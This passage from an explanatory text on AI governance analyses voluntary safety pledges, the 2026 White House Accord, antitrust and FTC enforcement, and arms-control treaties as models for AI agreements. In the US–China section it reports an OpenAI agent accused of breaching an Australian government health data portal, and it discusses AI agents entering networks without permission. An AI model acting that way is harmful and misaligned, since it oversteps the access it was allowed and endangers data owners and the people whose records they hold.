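If the Agency misses the second deadline, the developer should be able to ask a court to order the Agency to decide, but not to ask the court to approve the model. The definition of "Covered Model" needs a trigger that the developer cannot avoid by choosing a convenient test. The permit binds the developer but not the biotechnology firm, so paragraph 3 should also require the developer to include the pathogen ban in its contracts with customers through a flow-down clause.

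## Judging voluntary pledges and making them binding

Where no permit system exists, a company's public promise may be the only restraint on a dangerous model. A voluntary pledge creates no contract, but some pledges are much harder to break quietly than others. Five questions help a reader tell them apart:

1. Does the pledge promise an act that an outsider could measure?
2. Does it set a date?
3. Does it name someone outside the company to check?
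4. Does it attach a consequence to failure?
5. Does it stop the company from changing the promise alone?

The pledge "We take biological risks seriously" fails all five tests. "From 1 March 2027 we will give the Assessor every new model 30 days before release, and the Assessor will report whether we did" passes the first three. Few pledges pass the last two, because a company that accepts a penalty and gives up the power to amend the pledge has nearly signed a contract.

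Outsiders can ask these questions only if they can read the pledge, and the White House kept its August 2026 testing framework private.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises controls to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

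Trump called the agreement "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Mondaq notes that the agreement contains no penalty, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not require companies to publish their audits. On 3 December officials met the companies again, and the White House announced the dates that Reuters reported.

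| Question | Accord as signed | After 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable act? | Partly: an outsider can verify that an auditor exists, but not that controls are "robust" | Partly: the companies will adopt "minimum internal standards", which the announcement does not define |
| Date? | None | 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls; 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards and, as an aim, the board committee's review |
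| Named outside checker? | No, each company chooses its own | No |
| Consequence? | None | None |
| Protected from change by the company alone? | No | No |

The dates are an improvement, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. But a company could sign up an auditor on 30 December, show it nothing for a year and still meet the deadline. The board review pledge is even weaker, because it says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee first meets in June could still claim to have kept it. A better term would require each company to publish its auditor's name and the access it has given the auditor, and would let the auditor publish its findings by a fixed date.

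The promise of outside scrutiny may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have embedded evaluators. Any signatory without them would have to do more to keep the promise.

### How far companies kept the 2023 and 2024 pledges

The Accord had a predecessor in the eight commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. These covered matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

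Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for material that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company one point for each indicator the material showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

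The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be nearer the truth, because no company scored above 66.7%, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would be only 20.8%.

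These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero for security, though it may have good reasons not to publish. Other points were too easy to earn. The average for labelling audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies routinely do in their marketing. The study cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour, since nobody knows what they would have done without it. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system.

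At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and control severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. Because the pledge specified an act and a deadline, the next summit in February 2025, outsiders could check which companies had kept it. That month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

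METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower.

A published safety framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

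The study scored what the companies promised, not whether they did it. Many promises would be almost impossible to break, because companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who would decide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made one of the firmest pledges in the industry in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did.

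Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances.

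Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- **Competition.** If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.
- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.
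- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Cost.** Some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The argument about competition is serious, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. But Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it required a real sacrifice. Anthropic could also have responded to the uncertainty about biology with a better trigger, including an independent assessor and a backstop date, instead of a weaker duty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it would itself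 find reasonable.

The old pledge had effects. Anthropic says it built stronger filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply, and turned them on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. The pledge failed on the fifth question because Anthropic could rewrite it alone. Anthropic issued three further versions between April and May 2026, though it publishes marked-up copies showing each change.

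The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea of a joint slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms that each could verify, and none offered to stop first.

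### When "I will if you will" is enough

Whether a conditional promise works depends on what each company would do once the other had slowed down. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down for a year or race ahead. The numbers below show how much a company values each result, counting both profit and safety.

| Result | Value to a cautious company | Value to an ambitious company |
|---|---|---|
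| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the other slows | 3 | 6 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Two cautious companies can rely on the promise "I will slow down if you do". Once each knows the other has slowed, slowing is worth 4 and racing only 3, so neither needs the threat of a fine.

Companies need good evidence about each other, because slowing alone is the worst result. A cautious company will slow down only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. At exactly two-thirds, slowing and racing are each worth about 2.67 on average. That threshold is harder to reach with more companies. If a company has five competitors, each 90% likely to slow, and a single racer spoils the result, the chance that all five slow is only 59%, so the company races. Outside evaluators can raise companies' confidence in each other by confirming what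 each one is doing.

Two ambitious companies that promise to slow down will both break the promise. Each does better by racing, whether the other slows (6 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). They end up with 2 each, when keeping the promise would have given them 4 each. A penalty of 3 would solve the problem if it were certain to be imposed, because racing alone would then be worth 3, less than the 4 from keeping the promise. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the penalty has to be more than 4.

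One ambitious company is enough to ruin the arrangement, because a cautious company that expects its competitor to race will race too. An observer may not be able to tell which of them caused the failure.

No one can tell from public statements whether a company is ambitious. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google DeepMind supported him the same day. An ambitious company would say the same thing, since it gains most when others slow down and it does not. A drafter should therefore plan for ambitious companies and include a penalty.

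Two companies that each sincerely promise to slow down if the other does can still both keep racing, without breaking their word, because each is waiting for the other to start. A conditional pledge therefore needs a common starting date, a definition of slowing down, and someone to confirm that the condition is met. The calls for a pause that the Future of Life Institute examined did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

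### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow down may also be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to improve products more slowly can harm customers much as agreeing to raise prices does.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the essay and the supportive replies amounted to an agreement that would reduce the value of those subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI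 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint under the Sherman Act by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

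The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Chief executives who endorse an essay have not necessarily promised one another anything, and the replies set no pace, date or limit. Drafters face a trade-off, because a joint pledge that satisfies more of the five questions is more useful for safety but also looks more like an agreement that a court could strike down.

The antitrust risk also depends on what the pledge covers. Courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards, especially when competitors set them through an open process based on technical evidence. "We will release models only after an independent test for pathogen design" is therefore much easier to defend than "we will each release one model a year". Even so, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may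 raise antitrust concerns.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. An agency's promise not to prosecute would not stop private plaintiffs like these four, so the companies need a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence to antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved through a set procedure, and Congress could write a similar rule for AI safety.

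### Three ways a pledge gains legal force

Under deception law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead customers about something that matters to them. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an independent assessor tests every model before release, then releases three models that the assessor never tested. Even if no hospital's contract mentions the assessor, the FTC could act because the statement was false and could have influenced the hospitals' choice.

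The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. At that point it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it sent both companies legal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents. The FTC could therefore compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

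The FTC usually responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Such an order can turn a broken pledge into a binding duty. But deception law works only on specific claims, such as "We have hired an independent auditor", and not on statements that are mostly opinion, such as "our controls are robust". A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February, and then nobody who reads the new version is misled. Companies that promise nothing run the least risk, so strict enforcement may discourage precise pledges.

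**The EU code of practice.** The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code, which requires signatories with the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

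Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory can leave the code at any time, but its duties under the Act remain.

**State laws.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois goes further by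 requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors.

These laws address the fourth question by penalising a company for breaking its own commitments. But the company still chooses most of the wording. If its framework says that it "may consider" a pause, it complies by considering one. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the state laws. The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

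### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Pledges can work as a trial run for legislation. Published safety frameworks began as a voluntary policy in 2023, spread to twenty companies through the Seoul commitments, and are now a legal requirement in California and the EU. Anthropic claims that its own policy deserves some of the credit. Companies that test a duty voluntarily can show legislators that it is practical, and they then find it harder to argue that a law requiring it would be impossible to follow.

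The Accord could follow the same path, since its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already contains many of the Accord's principles. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Khan (2026) examined this plan in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

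The opposing argument is that a pledge removes the pressure to legislate. The day after the signing, before the companies had agreed a date for hiring auditors, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the Accord should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of "self-policing".

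Voluntary pledges seem to help pass laws when legislators already want to act, but otherwise give them an excuse not to. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. California and the EU did legislate, but they might have done so without the pledges. Pledges can also weaken the eventual law if legislators copy what companies were already willing to do.

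A company that wants its pledge to lead somewhere can reduce the danger of delay by promising to support a statute with the same terms by a given date. It can also bind itself in the meantime. In the running example, the developer could sign this contract with the institute that appoints the assessor:

> 1. From 1 March 2027, the Developer must not release a new Model until the Assessor has published a finding on whether it could help users design a pathogen.
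> 2. The Institute must ensure that the Assessor publishes the finding within 60 days of receiving the Model.
> 3. If the Developer breaks paragraph 1, the Institute may ask a court to order the Developer to withdraw the Model.
> 4. The Developer may not change or end this agreement without the Institute's written consent, unless a statute imposes the same duty.

This contract passes all five tests. The institute's promise in paragraph 2 is the consideration that an ordinary pledge lacks, so a court can enforce the agreement. The contract also avoids most of the antitrust problem because the developer makes it with an independent body, not a competitor. If several developers agreed among themselves to sign the same contract, that would again be an agreement between competitors, though a safety test is much easier to defend than a limit on how fast they may improve their models.

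The contract still lets the developer release a model after an alarming finding. Banning release in that case would protect the public better, but a developer that fears losing ground to competitors would be less likely to sign.

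## Negotiating agreements between states

If one country makes developers test models for the ability to design pathogens before release, a developer elsewhere can still release an untested model. States have to agree with one another to close that gap. Few international courts can force a state to honour an agreement, so negotiators have to give each state its own reasons to join, comply and stay.

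### Six choices for the drafter

Anyone drafting a treaty has to decide who must join before it takes effect, what to forbid, how members will check on one another, what non-members will lose, how the terms can change, and how a member can leave. The negotiators of four well-known treaties made different choices from one another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each ban a whole class of weapon. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

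| Choice | NPT | BWC | CWC | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join first | 43 states, including three nuclear powers | 22 states, including the same three | 65 states | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption |
| What members give up | Nuclear weapons, for all but five states | Biological agents with no peaceful justification | All chemical weapons | Listed chemicals, on a timetable |
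| How members check | Inspectors measure nuclear material | No inspections; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Declarations and inspections | Annual reports, plus measurements of the air |
| What non-members lose | Much civilian nuclear trade | Almost nothing | Trade in some listed chemicals | Trade in the listed chemicals and some products |
| How terms change | Amendments, which any of the five nuclear powers can block | Amendments bind only states that accept them | Simpler procedure for technical annexes | A vote can tighten existing limits for everyone |
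| How a member leaves | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | One year's notice, after four years |

The Montreal Protocol's rule for entry into force is the most useful model for AI because it considered the ratifying countries' share of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, as well as the number of countries. If an AI treaty required only fifty ratifications, fifty states without advanced chips could bring it into force and change nothing. Its drafters could instead require ratification by states that together hold, say, 80% of the world's AI computing power.

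Negotiators can also put off the hardest terms by first agreeing a framework treaty with general duties, then adding protocols on particular subjects. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* cites the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, whose members adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012. The protocol took effect in 2018, so this method is slow too.

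### North Korea and the limits of inspection

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States may have nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to receive, make or acquire them (Hood, 2026, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Each of these members must also sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors.

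Safeguards work like a financial audit. A state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but had no full safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It sent its first declaration that May. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that its nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared, and they suspected that it had hidden some plutonium.

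The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, even after the agency invoked its special inspection procedure in February 1993, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board declared North Korea in breach on 1 April and told the Security Council, which passed a resolution in May but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and the next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and new reactors.

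That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records. It claimed that only one day remained of the notice period it had started in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The inspectors detected the problem within months, so verification worked. Other states then had more than a decade to act, but never found a penalty or reward strong enough to change North Korea's course. The exit clause made this harder because it lets a state leave without any other state's agreement. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the treaty, quote the requirement that the departing state "decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A better clause would require a state that leaves to return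 what it obtained as a member, or keep it under inspection.

Inspectors can also miss what a state never declares. Iraq, another NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme that the IAEA uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Three of the nine (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty. But nuclear weapons are expensive, and many states rely on an ally's protection, so the treaty is not the only reason more states haven't built them.

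### Weapons bans with and without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other members could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

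Inspections would have been difficult because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. They might still have helped, since British and American experts who visited Soviet laboratories in 1991 saw equipment that was hard to explain by peaceful research. Members spent years negotiating an inspection protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

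The CWC is more intrusive. Members declare their weapons and certain chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

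Syria showed that a state can give up its declared chemical weapons and still have others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a real gain for a country at war. But Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the government responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of that investigation. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, and this was a minor penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

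### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they restrict some products that contain them. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by continuing to use these chemicals, but earns $200 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain them. If members buy 10% of those exports, staying out loses it $20 million in sales, so it stays out. Once members buy more than 25%, the lost sales exceed the savings, and the country does better by joining. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Richer members also pay into a fund that helps developing countries to switch.

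Members have repeatedly tightened existing limits without new ratifications. They first seek consensus on each adjustment. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. About six months later, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

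Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. There has still been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

Drafters of AI agreements should be careful about copying the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricts, and they could profit from selling substitutes. The gases also escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, while an AI training run leaves no such trace.

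### Do treaties usually work?

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They published their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose comparisons after seeing the results.

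Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The team found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman add that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harm, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for breaking them.

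The study also compared design choices in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better. Effects were largest when states signed and had faded by the time a treaty took legal force, so the negotiations themselves may have influenced governments.

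Reciprocity is one explanation for the trade exception. If one country imposes an unlawful tariff on another's timber, the other can raise its own tariffs in response. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that human rights treaties lack this reciprocity. A government cannot usefully answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. AI treaties have the same problem, because a state that answered a forbidden training run with one of its own would add to the danger. They therefore need a different penalty, such as the loss of access to chips.

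States choose which treaties to join. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by renouncing them, and its later compliance does not show that the treaty restrained it. Von Stein (2005) raised this problem about an International Monetary Fund rule in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract states likely to comply and still change what they do. This selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, if governments with bad records sign to improve their image.

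The evidence on enforcement has a similar problem. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply with little enforcement, but argued that many treaties require little more than states would do anyway. States may also accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. The link between enforcement and success therefore suggests, but does not prove, that adding a penalty would make a weak treaty succeed.

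Fariss argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that human rights monitors have become stricter, so a country can improve while reports about it stay just as critical. After he adjusted for this, countries that ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for rights. Lupu corrected for differences between countries that join treaties and those that don't. He found that the main treaty on women's rights improved those rights, but that the treaty against torture had no significant effect on torture.

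The combined figures also hide differences in the size of treaties' effects. Hoffman and colleagues converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty estimated to cut deaths by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, would score 4. One estimated to cut them by 40%, with a standard error of 25 points, would score only 1.6, although it may have saved far more lives. Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members once every country has joined a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol.

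The average is still a good reason to doubt a new treaty that contains only promises and reports. It is a weaker argument against inspections, because no penalty can work until someone detects a breach.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. States that join its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban.

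The convention exempts much of what worries people about advanced AI. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. A military laboratory that used AI to study pathogens would therefore fall outside the convention, though the BWC would still apply.

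Members can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first course and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU will rely on its AI Act.

By late October 2026 the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the treaty needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

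Even then, governments will mainly report on themselves to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose penalties. Global health rules already rely on self-reporting, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question those reports because governments can manipulate them. The convention may still influence national laws, but little in the treaty evidence suggests it would stop a government determined to ignore it.

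### The US–China dialogue

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and neither name specifies which systems it covers.

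InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side must share.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a channel for talks on AI, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These plans do not limit what either country may build.

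Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into networks in either country could trigger a notice. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, because they can only pass on warnings they have received. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

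There is a useful precedent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, states had agreed a convention that requires prompt notice of such accidents and lists what the notice must contain. An AI version could provide:

> Each State must require AI developers on its territory to report a Serious Incident to it within 24 hours of discovery. A Serious Incident occurs when an AI system enters a computer network without the owner's permission or disrupts an essential service. If the incident affects or may affect the other State, the first State must notify it within 12 hours of the developer's report. The notice must state the time, the networks affected and any known way to stop the harm, but need not reveal the model's weights or design. The other State may use the notice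 only to prevent or limit harm.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 are a response to Triolo's warning that the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. The clause would help with accidents that both governments want to contain, but neither could tell whether the other had concealed an incident. The clause would also leave out other countries. VOA notes that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

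Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

### A draft treaty to halt advanced AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has published a far more ambitious draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits depend on the number of operations used to train a model:

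| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to keep any group of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and could face sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt a forbidden project.

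The draft also restricts research, because better methods weaken any treaty limit based on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without approval. The drafters would have to keep lowering the limits or stop the research that produces these methods.

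Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would mean giving up useful AI, exposing commercial secrets and giving governments tools they could abuse. They also say that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than they do could reasonably decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Their calculations about verification are useful either way, because the parties to a milder treaty would also have to count chips.

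### What inspectors can and cannot verify

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes what a chip agreement might require. States would declare where their advanced chips are, give each one a unique identifier, and keep the most powerful ones at approved sites. Inspectors would have to confirm that few chips were at undeclared sites and that few of the declared chips lacked the required features.

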